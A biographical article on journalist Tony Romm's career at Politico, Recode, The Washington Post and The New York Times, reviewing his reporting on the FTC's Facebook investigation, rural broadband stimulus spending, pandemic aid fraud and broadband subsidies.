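# Tony Romm: A Career Reporting on Technology and Economic Policy

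## What jobs has Tony Romm held, and when?

Tony Romm is an American journalist who covers economic policy for The New York Times from Washington. He spent roughly the first decade of his career covering technology policy, including privacy rules, antitrust cases and broadband subsidies, at Politico, the technology site Recode and The Washington Post. The 2020 pandemic led him to cover the economy at The Post, first reporting on Congress and then tracking where federal money went. He moved to The Times in March 2025.

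| Start | Employer | Title | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By early 2010 | The Hill | Blogger, the Briefing Room | Political news |
| 2010, probably spring | Politico | Technology reporter, co-author of Morning Tech | Technology policy |
| Between 2011 and early 2017 | Politico Pro | Senior technology reporter | Technology policy |
| September 2016 | Politico Pro | New beat, based in New York | Technology policy nationwide |
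| March 2017 (announced) | Recode | Senior editor, policy and politics | Technology policy |
| 20 February 2018 | The Washington Post | Technology policy reporter, later senior | Washington and Silicon Valley |
| 8 July 2021 | The Washington Post | Congressional economic policy reporter | Taxes and spending in Congress |
| About 1 May 2023 | The Washington Post | Washington accountability reporter | How federal economic policy works out |
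| 10 March 2025 | The New York Times | Economic policy correspondent | Economic policy |

Most of these dates come from memos that editors send to staff when they hire or promote someone. Chris Roush reprints many of them on his news site about business journalism. The memos are good evidence for titles and starting dates, because the people writing them had just made the appointment, but poor evidence of how good a reporter is, because editors announcing a promotion can be expected to praise the person. *Washington Post’s Romm joining economics team* (Roush, 2023) reprints in full an April 2023 memo in which The Post's editors called Romm "a powerhouse reporter – ambitious, fast and scoopy". Some of the dates were also only planned. In that memo the editors gave his start as 1 May "or as soon as we can replace him on the Hill", so the table has "about" before the date.

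### The Hill and Politico, to 2017

Romm grew up in Philadelphia and earned a bachelor's degree at American University in Washington, where he studied journalism and international relations, according to the memo in Roush (2018), *Washington Post hires Recode’s Romm to cover tech*. He then wrote for the Briefing Room, a blog at the congressional newspaper The Hill.

Romm left The Hill abruptly. Citing unnamed sources, Adweek's *Politico Acquires Another Blogger From The Hill* reports that he gave two weeks' notice on a Friday morning and was asked to leave by the end of the day. The article is undated, but it treats as recent news that Politico had also hired Kim Hart from The Hill, where she wrote the technology blog Hillicon Valley, and it refers to her work at Politico in the future tense. VandeHei (2010), then Politico's executive editor, told his staff about Hart on 21 April 2010 and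 said she would start in May. Romm therefore most likely resigned in late April or May of 2010, and he had certainly joined Politico by mid-November.

Politico was hiring to expand its policy coverage, according to the April memo. The company had started in 2007 with coverage of Congress, the White House and campaigns. It had since done well with health care, where it had a newsletter called Pulse, and VandeHei wanted to apply the same formula of "smart morning products, newsy blogs and analysis" to several other areas of policy. Romm helped launch the technology newsletter, Morning Tech. Politico (2010) listed him as its co-author in a press release of 15 November, so the newsletter probably began between late spring and autumn of that year.

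A policy newsletter is an email sent before the working day starts to people whose jobs depend on one area of government, such as lobbyists, congressional aides, agency lawyers and companies' Washington staff. Under Alexandra Levine, a later writer of Morning Tech, the newsletter went out at 6 a.m. every weekday, and she chose each day what to cover and how to present it, according to the University of North Carolina (UNC) in its introduction to a podcast with her. Such readers already know what the Federal Communications Commission does. They want to hear that a hearing has moved or that a draft bill is circulating before the people they argue with do. Marty Kady, the editor of Politico Pro, called Morning Tech a "daily must read briefing on technology policy" in the memo in Roush (2019), *Politico hires Levine to write the Morning Tech newsletter*. The newsletter was still running when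 Katherine Long took it over in October 2025, as Roush (2025) reported in *Politico taps Long for tech team and Morning Tech newsletter*.

Politico Pro offered more detail to much the same kind of reader. In that November press release, Politico announced it as a subscription service that would cover the politics of energy, technology and health care, starting in February 2011. The main site stayed free. The company planned a team of more than 40 journalists, about as many as all of Politico had employed when it began publishing, and called the venture its largest investment in journalism since then. VandeHei said political and policy professionals wanted someone to "tell them what really matters and tell them first". Tim Grieve, his editor for the new service, complained that rival publications for this market produced "dry recitations of hearings and meetings", and said he would put the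 money into reporters with human sources instead. Romm, who had followed Hart from The Hill, was one of about half a dozen reporters on the technology team she ran.

He stayed at Politico for nearly seven years, and the work seems to have shaped him. He covered narrow subjects for readers who already understood them and paid in large part for speed. His later editors at The Post repeatedly praised him for being fast. In the memo in Roush (2021), *Romm named economic policy reporter at Washington Post*, they credited him with helping the paper beat its rivals to news of Twitter's ban on Donald Trump, and two years later with repeated scoops on President Biden's Build Back Better bill.

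The date of Romm's promotion to senior technology reporter is the least certain in the record. Kady announced it as part of a reorganisation of the Pro technology team, which covered subjects from data privacy to net neutrality (whether internet providers must treat all traffic alike). He said Romm had "star power on the tech beat", and Adweek's *POLITICO Pro Announces Promotions and Additions*, also undated, called Romm one of the team's original members. Eric Engleman rose from deputy technology editor to technology editor in the same reorganisation. Talking Biz News, Roush's site, had earlier reported Engleman's hiring as deputy from Bloomberg News, which he had joined only in January 2011. Romm's promotion therefore came after that month and before he left Politico in 2017. It was probably not near the start of that period, since Engleman had to move from Bloomberg to Politico and then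 be promoted.

In September 2016, Kady announced that Romm would move to New York and take on a wider beat, covering technology policy across the country, including the people who influenced it in New York and Silicon Valley, while keeping "a heavy dose of Washington policy coverage". The memo announcing the change, in Roush (2016), *Politico names tech reporter, hires energy and financial services reporters from Bloomberg*, also confirms that Romm was at Politico before Pro existed. He held the new beat for about six months.

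### Recode and The Washington Post, 2017 to 2025

In March 2017, Recode's editor, Dan Frommer, announced that Romm would join as senior editor for policy and politics. Recode was a news site about the business of Silicon Valley, founded in 2014 by the journalists Kara Swisher and Walt Mossberg and bought by Vox Media the following year. Frommer said that before the 2016 election he had expected Recode to spend little time on policy that year, and the role was not in the site's growth plans. He thought Donald Trump's victory made American policy and politics "one of the biggest business stories in the world". Roush (2017), in *Recode hires data editor, politics and policy editor*, took these remarks from another outlet's account of Frommer's note to staff.

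At Politico Pro, Romm had covered technology for people who worked on policy, but Frommer wanted him to cover policy for people who followed technology companies, because he thought the two would increasingly "collide". Although Romm was now a senior editor, Frommer said he would keep breaking news where policy met technology.

He was there for less than a year. On 8 February 2018 The Washington Post announced that it had hired him as a technology policy reporter, based in Washington and starting on 20 February. His new editors wanted him to document how companies such as Apple, Facebook and Google dealt with the government as demands for regulation grew. As evidence of his record, they cited his Politico stories on the mismanagement of federal broadband money and on Apple's break with Trump during the 2016 campaign.

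Over the next three years he became senior tech policy reporter, though his editors, who used the title in July 2021, didn't say when he got it. By then he had largely stopped doing that job. When the pandemic hit the economy in 2020, Romm began helping the economics reporters, with a series of dispatches on how the damage varied across the country. He still covered some technology (the Twitter story dates from January 2021), and early in 2021 he was on Capitol Hill, following the stimulus bill to passage and then the infrastructure negotiations. On 8 July 2021 The Post made him congressional economic policy reporter, effective immediately. His beat had begun to change more than a year earlier, so his title is a bad guide to what he covered in 2020 and the first half of 2021.

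In the congressional job, he covered the main fiscal fights of Biden's first two years, especially the trillion-dollar infrastructure package and Build Back Better, which nearly collapsed before its surprise revival. He also conceived and led the Covid Money Trail, The Post's 2022 series on federal pandemic spending. In early 2023, he covered Washington's response to what his editors called the biggest bank failure since the Great Recession.

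That series led fairly directly to his next post. On 10 April 2023 The Post named him Washington accountability reporter on its economics team, a new position that, like his 2021 appointment, formalized work he was already doing. Accountability reporting means checking whether officials, agencies or companies did what they promised or what the law required. The editors had noticed that many reporters cover a bill until the president signs it, but far fewer go back later to see whether the money reached anyone or, in the memo's words, got "snagged on the rocks of waste, fraud and bureaucratic inertia". Romm was to report on how the large economic laws of the previous few years were carried out, and on federal spending more generally.

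Romm was also to help watch the regulators responsible for the financial and technology industries, so technology was still part of his beat in 2023, as one of several industries. He held the post until early 2025, when he left the paper after seven years. Roush (2025), in *Washington Post’s Romm departing for new opportunity*, reported on 21 February that he was leaving and gave his last title slightly differently, as economic policy and accountability reporter.

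### The New York Times, since March 2025

Three days later, Ellen Pollock, business editor of The New York Times, announced Romm as "our new economic policy correspondent", starting on 10 March 2025, in a memo quoted in Roush (2025), *NY Times hires Romm to cover economic policy*. She called economic policy "a familiar role" and mentioned technology only as something he had covered earlier. When Romm writes about artificial intelligence for The Times, he does so as an economic policy reporter rather than a technology reporter.

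Romm covered technology for most of Trump's first term, until the pandemic. Pollock wrote that he had covered economic policy at The Post, where he broke stories during both the Biden administration and the first Trump administration. Her sentence could be misread to mean that he covered economics for all of Trump's first term.

His brief at The Times has since grown to include the Trump administration as well as economic policy. In December 2025 the paper's podcast The Daily introduced him as "a reporter in Washington covering economic policy and the Trump administration". In that episode, The New York Times' *Trump Says the Economy Is Good. Is It?*, Romm discussed Trump's efforts to take control of the argument over the cost of living, and Ben Casselman, the paper's chief economics correspondent, explained what the latest economic data meant. Romm was still covering economic policy on 20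 April 2026, when *Trump Administration to Begin Refunding $166 Billion in Tariffs* (Romm, 2026) reported the first steps towards paying back duties that the Supreme Court had struck down in February. Economic policy correspondent is therefore the best description of his job in December 2026, though the latest evidence for it is from April.

Editors introduced or promoted Romm in five staff memos between 2016 and 2025, and none of them credited him with a journalism award. This is weak evidence that he had not won one. Such announcements do tend to mention prizes. In the memo about Romm's move to New York, Kady noted that a new education reporter had been a national finalist for an award, and Talking Biz News listed two awards that Engleman had won. But editors leave things out, and they may not mention a team's prize in a memo about one of its members.

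## What did he report about technology companies and their regulators?

Romm covered the investigation of Facebook that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, conducted after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The inquiry was confidential by law, but Romm reported a good deal of what the two sides were privately discussing in the six months before the FTC settled the case for $5 billion in July 2019. The Washington Post's editors mentioned his reporting on the investigation in both memos giving him new posts, in 2021 and 2023.

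### The earlier order against Facebook

The case depended on an earlier Facebook settlement. In November 2011 the Federal Trade Commission accused the company of telling users they could keep their information private and then repeatedly sharing it. For instance, Facebook let people restrict their data to "Friends Only", but outside apps that those friends used could still collect it. To settle the charges, Facebook agreed to stop misrepresenting its privacy practices and to get users' express consent before sharing their information beyond what their privacy settings allowed. It also had to maintain a privacy program and undergo independent audits every two years for 20 years.

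The Federal Trade Commission made the order final in August 2012. One commissioner, J. Thomas Rosch, dissented, partly because Facebook had expressly denied liability. The agency calls it the 2012 order, while The Post usually dates it to 2011.

Each violation of a final order can bring a civil penalty. The maximum was $16,000 in 2011 and $40,000 by 2018, so a company with hundreds of millions of users could in theory owe an enormous amount.

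In March 2018, news reports revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, held data on tens of millions of Facebook users. The data came from a personality quiz app that about 270,000 people had installed. The app had also collected information about their friends, who had not consented. Later estimates put the total at 87 million.

The FTC suspected that Facebook had broken the order by letting apps do this. In its eventual complaint, the Federal Trade Commission (2019) alleged that Facebook shared friends' data even when those friends had chosen more restrictive settings. The agency alleged that four months after the order became final, Facebook removed a warning about this from its main privacy page and kept sharing the data. Facebook announced in April 2014 that it would stop, but the FTC alleged that some sharing lasted until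 at least June 2018.

### What Romm reported before the settlement

Romm had been at The Post for less than a month when the scandal broke. In *Facebook may have violated FTC privacy deal, say former federal officials*, published on 18 March 2018, Craig Timberg and Romm (2018) quoted two people who had worked on the original order. David Vladeck, who had run the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said the data sharing raised "serious questions about compliance". At $40,000 for each of 50 million people, the maximum fine came to $2 trillion, though Vladeck thought such a penalty unlikely. Facebook rejected "any suggestion of violation" and said it had respected people's privacy settings. Timberg and Romm had informed opinion from former officials but could not yet report what the agency was doing.

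Bloomberg reported within days that the FTC was investigating, and the agency confirmed it on 26 March, according to 9to5Google's *FTC confirms open Facebook probe following controversial data practices* (2018). On 8 April, Timberg and Romm (2018) reported in *Facebook could face record fine, say former FTC officials* that three former officials thought another lapse might also violate the order. Facebook had just disclosed that outsiders had used its search tools to collect data on most of its 2.2 billion users.

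Nine months later, on 18 January 2019, Romm and Elizabeth Dwoskin reported that the five commissioners had met privately to discuss a record fine. It was his first story about the agency's internal deliberations, and it relied on three unnamed people. An expanded version ran in the Los Angeles Times as *U.S. regulators consider slapping Facebook with a record-setting fine, sources say* (2019). The record at the time was the $22.5 million that Google had paid in 2012, and the reporters expected a "much larger" sum. They also warned that commissioners do not always follow their staff. In an earlier Google case, the staff had recommended a challenge, but the commissioners voted unanimously to close the investigation. Axios (2019), crediting the pair, said the fine "could exceed $22.5 million", and the eventual fine was more than 200 times that amount.

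Four weeks later, on 14 February, Romm correctly reported the scale of the fine. Writing alone in *US, Facebook negotiating record multibillion-dollar fine after privacy lapses*, Romm (2019) said that Facebook and the FTC were negotiating a fine in the billions but had not agreed on an amount. One of his two sources said Facebook had expressed initial concern about the FTC's demands. *US regulators under scrutiny as they look to punish Facebook* reported that the company later expected a penalty of $3 billion to $5 billion, which two senators called "a bargain" for Facebook.

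On 18 April, Romm (2019) reported in *Federal investigation of Facebook could hold Mark Zuckerberg accountable on privacy* that regulators were looking at Zuckerberg's past statements on privacy and considering new oversight of his leadership. The Washington Times (2019) credited The Post with reporting this first and said NBC News had also reported it.

The Philadelphia Inquirer ran the full text as *Federal Facebook investigation could hold Zuckerberg accountable on privacy, sources say* (2019). It drew on unnamed sources and documents. Two people said that one idea in the talks would require Zuckerberg or other executives to periodically certify the company's privacy practices to its board. Romm added that he did not know whether this idea was still under consideration. Another source said Facebook had "fought fiercely" to shield Zuckerberg.

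The documents concerned the earlier case. Through a freedom of information request, The Post had obtained an undated draft of the original order that named Zuckerberg personally, which would have exposed him to fines for later violations. The FTC had dropped his name by about April 2011. It had also considered making Facebook give up ill-gotten gains, and the draft had "xxx" in place of the sum, but the agency removed that clause too. This evidence didn't depend on anyone's account of a private conversation, and it showed that the agency had already backed away once from holding Zuckerberg liable.

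Romm was not always the first to report a story. McLaughlin and Stoller (2019) reported for Bloomberg on 12 July, in *Privacy Settlement Approved by FTC*, that the commissioners had voted three to two to approve a settlement of about $5 billion.

On 22 July, two days before the official announcement, The Post published Romm's reconstruction of the whole investigation, based on ten people familiar with it. The Daily Herald also ran it, as *Facebook vs the feds*. Romm reported that by the end of 2018, the FTC's investigators had concluded that Facebook had broken the order. They used the number of users who had seen misleading privacy disclosures to calculate a theoretical maximum fine in the tens of billions of dollars. Facebook thought it owed hundreds of millions at most and would win in court. It offered more partly to protect Zuckerberg, and its internal briefing papers indicated that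 it was willing to abandon the talks rather than accept an order against him. Facebook also fought the FTC staff's attempt to have the order list his public statements about privacy. Facebook and the FTC declined to comment.

Before the FTC released its complaint, Romm also reported that the agency would accuse Facebook of misleading users about phone numbers and facial recognition, according to *Tony Romm*, an index of his stories kept by the Benton Institute, a non-profit that follows communications policy.

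### How the settlement compared

The FTC announced its settlement with Facebook on 24 July 2019, confirming the main points of Romm's reporting. The penalty was $5 billion, almost 20 times the largest previous privacy or data security penalty anywhere. The complaint included the phone numbers, which Facebook had collected for a security feature and then also used for advertising, and a facial recognition setting that was on by default for tens of millions of people.

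The FTC's treatment of Zuckerberg fell between the possibilities Romm had described. The agency did not put him personally under order, but he must certify every quarter that Facebook is complying with the required privacy program, and every year that it is complying with the order as a whole. He faces civil and criminal penalties if he certifies falsely. These terms are stricter than the idea Romm reported in April, under which executives would have answered to Facebook's own board. The board also had to set up an independent privacy committee to end what the FTC called Zuckerberg's "unfettered control" over privacy decisions.

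The most debatable claim in Romm's July account is that the FTC "settled for less". The tens of billions were a theoretical maximum, calculated much like Vladeck's trillions, and Romm reported that the agency knew a judge might not grant even a multibillion-dollar fine. The agency had a budget of $306 million; Facebook had taken in about $55 billion the year before. The Republican commissioners later said they would have been "highly unlikely" to win such extensive changes to Facebook's conduct in court. The two Democrats voted against the deal. One of them, Chopra, argued in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2019) that the violations resulted directly from Facebook's advertising business, which made money from mass surveillance of its users. If he was right, a fine and more paperwork would not remove the cause of the violations.

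Stronger evidence of Facebook's resistance came out after the settlement. Around 1 October, The Post published a white paper it had obtained through an open-records request. Facebook's lawyers had written it for the FTC on 28 February 2019, two weeks after Romm's story about the multibillion-dollar talks. According to the Daily Herald's version of the story, *How Facebook initially tried to fight a multibillion dollar U.S. fine*, the lawyers called the proposed penalty "unconstitutional, unlawful and unsupported by the allegations". They argued that users had suffered no injury such as a loss of money, that Facebook had not profited from the alleged violations, and that Google's $22.5 million penalty was a fair comparison. Romm's editors credited him in 2023 with breaking stories about Facebook's attempt to fight the fine.

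The white paper confirms that Facebook fought hard, but it doesn't show how much the FTC had asked for, because the agency had blacked out key numbers. The Post said it was unclear whether regulators had ever proposed the fine of tens of billions of dollars to Facebook. Fortune (2019) retold the story without this caveat and reported that the lawyers had called a fine of that size unconstitutional. Facebook told The Post that $5 billion already exceeded what the FTC could have won in court.

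In 2023 the FTC tried to reopen the settlement to stop Facebook's parent company, by then called Meta, from making money on data from people under 18. Meta sued that November, arguing that the agency could not constitutionally tighten an existing agreement on its own, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Asks Appeals Court to Tell FTC it Cannot Reopen Privacy Case* (2023).

Romm traced some of the FTC's weakness to Congress, which had passed no national privacy law, and also covered the fight over such laws elsewhere. California adopted one in 2018 that let residents see the personal information companies held about them and stop its sale. In 2019, he reported that retailers, marketers and technology companies were seeking sweeping changes to the law before it took effect. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, had urged six visiting Democratic lawmakers to write a federal law, but some lawmakers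 and privacy advocates told Romm that Apple had put little effort into supporting one.

### Apple and the 2016 Republican convention

Romm's best-known story from Politico also concerned Apple. On 18 June 2016 he reported that the company had told Republican leaders it would give no money or other support to the party's convention in Cleveland, because of Trump's comments about women, immigrants and minorities. He cited two sources familiar with Apple's plans. MacDailyNews' *Apple refuses to aid 2016 GOP presidential convention over Trump comments* (2016) quoted the story and credited it to him.

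Apple declined to comment, and Fortune (2016) noted later that month that neither the company nor the party would confirm the report. A convention spokeswoman said only that "a variety of major tech partners" were taking part. Mount (2016) found in *Apple Is One Tech Giant That Will Be Sitting Out* that Facebook, Google and Microsoft all planned to help in some way, but HP did not.

The sums were small. In 2008 Apple contributed about $140,000 in computers and other equipment, either to each party's convention, according to Mount, or to the two together, according to The Washington Times (2016). The story was news because of Apple's reason for refusing. In the 2018 memo that Roush reprinted, the Post's editors called it "Apple's sharp split with Donald Trump", but the two had fallen out publicly months before Romm's story. In February 2016 Trump called for a boycott of Apple after it refused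 to unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in the San Bernardino shooting. Romm showed that the quarrel was affecting how the company dealt with the Republican Party.

### Russian accounts, antitrust and automated messages

By September 2017, when Romm was at Recode, Congress was asking how Russian agents had used social media during the 2016 election. Pullen (2017) reported in *Russia Investigation* that Twitter briefed the Senate Intelligence Committee behind closed doors on 28 September. Starting from accounts that Facebook had shared, the company had found 179 more that were related or linked. None of the accounts had registered as advertisers. The Benton Institute's *Russian Interference in 2016 US Election, Bots, & Misinformation* lists a story on the discovery from Vox, whose parent company owned Recode. Romm may have written the story, but the listing has no byline, so it is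 not safe to credit him with it.

In late 2018, Romm covered a report prepared for the Senate that found Russian operatives had used every major social media platform to help elect Trump, and had worked even harder to support him once he was in office. The Benton Institute's *Tony Romm* includes that story and another about Facebook investigating whether a group backed by the Democratic donor Reid Hoffman had broken the company's rules with misleading news pages aimed at American voters.

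The Post's editors also credited Romm with exclusives on state and federal antitrust inquiries into Facebook and Google. In late summer 2019, he reported that the Justice Department was coordinating its review of online platforms with state attorneys general and might soon demand documents from companies. His source was Makan Delrahim, the department's antitrust chief.

Lawsuits followed in 2020. Facebook (2021) asked a court to dismiss the cases against it, arguing that the FTC had offered no facts to support its claim that the company held more than 60% of a market. Federal trial judges ruled against Google over search in August 2024 and over advertising technology in April 2025, but in November 2025 another judge ruled that the FTC had failed to prove Meta held a monopoly.

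In the 2021 memo in Roush, the editors also mentioned Romm's coverage of robocalls (automated phone calls), which they said had become "a plague" for many American hospitals, and of the "secretive use of robo-texts" (automated text messages) in the 2020 presidential campaign. They gave each subject only a phrase, so the memo is evidence of what he covered but contains little about what he found. They credited him only with helping on the January 2021 scoop about Twitter's ban of Trump, which suggests that he shared the work with colleagues.

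## What did his investigations of federal spending find, and were they disputed?

Romm's two largest investigations of federal spending were a 2015 Politico article on rural broadband and the 2022 Covid Money Trail series. Both covered emergency money that Congress wanted agencies to spend quickly. The agencies and companies involved objected to some of his conclusions but rarely challenged his figures.

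### Rural broadband and the 2009 stimulus

The Rural Utilities Service, a small agency within the Department of Agriculture, began in the New Deal as the Rural Electrification Administration, which lent money to bring power lines to farms. It later financed telephone and internet networks as well. The 2009 stimulus law gave it $2.5 billion for broadband. Because it lent part of this money, the agency could award about $3.5 billion. In September 2011 its head, Jonathan Adelstein, told Congress that the money would bring new or improved service to nearly 7 million rural Americans.

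In *Wired to fail*, Romm (2015) reported on 28 July that the agency had failed to deliver on this promise. Roughly half of its nearly 300 construction projects had not drawn all the money awarded to them, and they would forfeit whatever remained at the end of September. As much as $277 million was still undrawn. The agency had also cancelled 42 projects before paying them anything, so as many as 430,000 rural residents missed out on the planned service. Under the stimulus rules, it could not give the cancelled projects' money to other applicants after September 2010.

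Romm thought haste explained part of the failure. The Obama administration wanted "shovel-ready" projects, but broadband networks take a long time to design and permit. The agency had to commit all its money by 30 September 2010 without a full map of where service was poor. Earlier, lawmakers had pushed it to take more risk. During the Bush administration, Senator Tom Harkin complained that its demands on applicants had left $1.6 billion unspent.

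His main example was Lake County, Minnesota, which won $66 million, mostly in loans, for a fiber network in an area with about 16,000 residents. The agency had rejected the county's first application, partly because of its business plan, and then approved a second almost twice as large. Internal documents obtained by Politico showed that officials had identified "several items of risk" in that proposal. The county had not allowed properly for burying cable during the Minnesota winter and lacked permission to use the local electric utilities' poles, and both problems caused delays. In late 2014 the agency temporarily stopped payments, and the county had to put up $15 million in local taxes. By May 2015 the network had 300 to 400 subscribers.

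Romm combined new records with older audits. He reported the 430,000 figure after a Freedom of Information request revealed the full extent of the cancelled awards. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, had already reported the 42 cancellations, worth $325 million, in *Recovery Act* (2014). It had also found that the agency could not show how the program had affected broadband access. Mark Goldstein of GAO told Romm that the program had spent $3 billion "and we really don't know what became of it".

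The article repeated a finding from a 2005 inspector general's report that the agency had put $103.4 million in earlier loans and grants into 64 communities near large cities. Next TV's *Broadband Stimulus Plan Stumbles* wrongly presented this as Politico's own finding. Cable companies had long complained that the government was paying for networks in places they already served. Several industry figures shared Romm's article, including an executive at Mediacom, which had lobbied against the Lake County network.

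### The replies and the final results

Telecompetitor, a trade news site, called the article "scathing yet apparently heavily researched" but doubted the program had fallen that far short. It asked whether the "several hundred thousand people" reached so far were everyone who could get the service or only those who had signed up.

Adelstein's 7 million was the number of people who might get better service if everything went to plan. The agency's 2014 estimate of about 728,000 was the number of expected subscribers, most of them households. Romm explained late in the article that the larger number had always been theoretical, but near the top he contrasted 7 million residents with "hundreds of thousands" as if both counted the same thing. This made the shortfall look much worse than it was. According to GAO, the agency had cut its subscriber estimate by only 14% after removing the cancelled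 projects.

Later official figures allow a like-for-like comparison. They come from the Rural Utilities Service's *Broadband Initiatives Program Final Report* (2016), except for the 5.8 million figure, which is an estimate by service providers reported in the Benton Institute's *USDA Funding Expands Broadband Access to Nearly Six Million Rural Residents, Workers*.

| Measure | Original plan | Result |
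| --- | --- | --- |
| People who could get service | Nearly 7 million | 5.8 million |
| Subscribers | 847,239 | 334,830 by the final report |
| Construction projects | 297 | 247 fully operational, 8 partly |
| Money for those projects | $3.425 billion | $2.893 billion |

Two of the largest recipients told Telecompetitor that their projects had gone well. TDS Telecom had completed 43 of its 44 projects and drawn the money for them. Windstream had received all the money for 17 of its 18 awards. Windstream had made service available to 356,297 households, but only 38,560 new customers had signed up, and about 30,000 existing customers had switched to faster service.

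The agency's administrator, Brandon McBride, said these companies were typical, but that probably wasn't true of the weaker projects. GAO had found that organizations new to borrowing from the agency received 38% of the original awards but accounted for 64% of the cancellations.

McBride also said that recipients had drawn more than 90% of the money and that all but a few projects would meet their goals. His first claim is consistent with Romm's reporting, since the undrawn $277 million was about 9% of the $3.1 billion awarded to the surviving projects. Half of the projects could still be owed money if most were owed fairly little. GAO had noted that payments could lag behind construction, so a project with money left to draw was not necessarily unfinished.

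McBride's forecast was largely right. All 255 surviving projects were at least partly operating by the final report. They received about $207 million less than the agency had awarded them, so Romm was right that a large sum would go unused. He had also warned that the projects might "squander" the money, but the department said more than half of them came in under budget, which saved nearly $113 million that went back to the Treasury.

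The replies did not address his criticism of the cancellations. In its final report, the agency attributed the cancellations to "rigorous project oversight", but its officials had given GAO less flattering reasons, including recipients' financial difficulties.

They also did not address the complaint that nobody knew whom the program had helped. The agency had never asked whether new subscribers already had some broadband before the stimulus. An earlier audit by USDA's inspector general checked 247 payments worth $146 million and found them generally supported, but it also found weak controls for measuring results. GAO recommended that USDA report its results each year against the goal of 728,733 subscribers, and USDA agreed. In August 2018, USDA said it would not apply new goals to a program that had stopped taking applications, and GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented. The last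 published count was 46% of the goal, although the networks could still add customers.

### The Covid Money Trail

Congress passed six pandemic laws in two years, worth more than $5 trillion in total, much more than the 2009 stimulus. Romm led The Post's series, but some reprints of its stories have no byline, so it is safer to credit their findings to The Post than to him alone.

In spring 2022 The Washington Post reported on fraud in unemployment benefits. The Labor Department's inspector general had estimated at least $163 billion in overpayments by extrapolating from a sample of payments. The Post compared this estimate with state data and found that the government had recovered just over $4 billion, or about 2.4%. The $163 billion includes payments made in error as well as fraud, though it is often mistaken for the amount stolen.

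The reporters wrote that criminals filed claims in other people's names, often with software that could send thousands at once, and traded advice in groups on the messaging service Telegram. In Florida, Terri Yearby received a tax form listing about $3,700 in benefits that someone else had collected in her name. The reporters also revealed a dispute inside the government over Labor Department rules, which had forced the department's inspector general to subpoena 54 states and territories separately for their claims data until the White House stepped in.

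On 6 May 2022 Romm reported that Texas had used about $1 billion in pandemic aid to help pay for Operation Lone Star, Governor Greg Abbott's campaign to arrest migrants at the Mexican border. This use of the money involved no theft and perhaps nothing illegal. The Texas Tribune ran the full text as *How federal pandemic aid helped Texas pay for Greg Abbott’s border mission* (2022).

Texas used federal money to pay the salaries of public health and safety workers, which freed the state money that would otherwise have paid them. Officials then moved that state money to the governor's office for the border operation, about $480 million in January 2022 and $495 million in April. One of Abbott's advisers called this "just a swap". A state budget office confirmed that at least $975 million in border spending came from money freed in this way.

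Romm wrote that the transfers "appear to be legal". The Post had obtained an early draft of the 2020 relief law that barred states from replacing their own spending with federal aid, but Congress left that ban out of the final bill. The law still limited the aid to costs that a state had not already budgeted for by late March 2020. Romm told Texas Standard, a public radio program, that the Treasury's inspector general was starting to look at whether the spending was allowed.

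That office confirmed within days that it was reviewing Texas's use of the fund, and did not rule out taking money back. Abbott's spokeswoman said the state had followed federal guidance, according to The Texas Tribune's *Treasury Department opens investigation into Gov. Greg Abbott’s use of federal funds* (2022).

The review was probably *Desk Review of State of Texas' Use of Coronavirus Relief Fund Proceeds*, which Harker (2023) sent to the Treasury. Outside accountants had begun it in September 2021, eight months before Romm's story. They rated the risk of improper spending as high and questioned $17.3 million, most of it for distance learning equipment. *Final Determination on Corrective Actions for Desk Review of State of Texas'* (Treasury OIG, 2026) records that Texas later documented $15.5 million of this and returned the other $1.7 million, and that the inspector general closed the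 matter in May 2026. The letter does not mention the border operation. The accountants had looked only at spending up to June 2021, before the two transfers Romm described, so their review neither supports nor undermines his story.

In December 2022, The Washington Post's *‘The more you submit, the more we get paid’* described how Blueacorn, a company that processed applications for the government's roughly $800 billion small-business loan program, allegedly overlooked signs of fraud while collecting about $1 billion in fees. Most of the evidence came from the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, which gave The Post its report in advance. The subcommittee found that Blueacorn and another company, Womply, had together handled nearly one in three of the program's loans in 2021.

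Later that month The Washington Post examined the offices responsible for catching such fraud. Federal watchdogs had received about $480 million in new money to oversee the $5 trillion, or roughly one cent for every $100. The Post found that Congress had given five key inspectors general $26 million less than requested over two years. Congress had also taken $20 million from oversight of small-business aid to help pay for the infrastructure law.

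### Phone and internet subsidies

Romm had reported on aid for phone and internet bills before the series began. In the 2023 memo that Roush reprinted, Romm's editors credited him with breaking stories about "the collapse of a program to help lower-income Americans pay their phone bills". They did not name the program, but it was almost certainly Lifeline, a federal subsidy that dates from the Reagan administration.

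The Washington Post's *Lacking a Lifeline* (2021) reported that an estimated 33 million households qualified for the Lifeline program but few used it, because of poor service and years of government mismanagement. Slate interviewed Romm, the story's author, in *The Failing Lifeline for Low-Income Americans* (2021). Lifeline was still operating years later, so "collapse" was too strong a word.

In December 2020, Congress created a second subsidy, the Emergency Broadband Benefit, which paid internet companies up to $50 a month for each eligible household. The companies were supposed to take that sum off the customer's bill. In late 2021, the infrastructure law replaced it with the Affordable Connectivity Program, which generally paid $30 a month and had stronger consumer protections. The two programs together cost about $17 billion.

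*U.S. aid program to keep people online was riddled with deception, fraud* (Romm, 25 October 2022) examined both programs. Romm interviewed nearly three dozen people and used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain thousands of consumer complaints and data on nearly 200,000 subscribers.

Most of the price increases and speed cuts occurred under the first program. Customers complained that AT&T, Charter and Verizon required them to accept a higher price or a slower connection to get the discount. AT&T told some customers with its fastest service to switch to plans one-third as fast. The company said its computer systems could at first handle the benefit only on certain plans. Verizon changed course after a public outcry.

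Romm's data covered subscribers who had qualified by saying they had a child at a school in a high-poverty area. More than 143,000 had never supplied the child's name, and nearly 20,000 had named a school at least 50 miles from home. Seventy-five families in and around Jamaica, Queens, had signed up with Boost Mobile and listed schools in Alaska. Boost's owner, Dish, said independent shops sold its services, and AT&T said it had relied on the government's system to decide who was eligible.

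The inspector general of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which ran the subsidy, had already warned in November 2021 about fraud through school enrollments. Romm's data gave a much better idea of the problem's size, but could not show how many applicants had cheated. When the FCC made everyone in this group reapply, fewer than 5% requalified that year. FCC aides thought this was partly because poor families are hard to reach, which would mean that thousands of people lost help they were entitled to.

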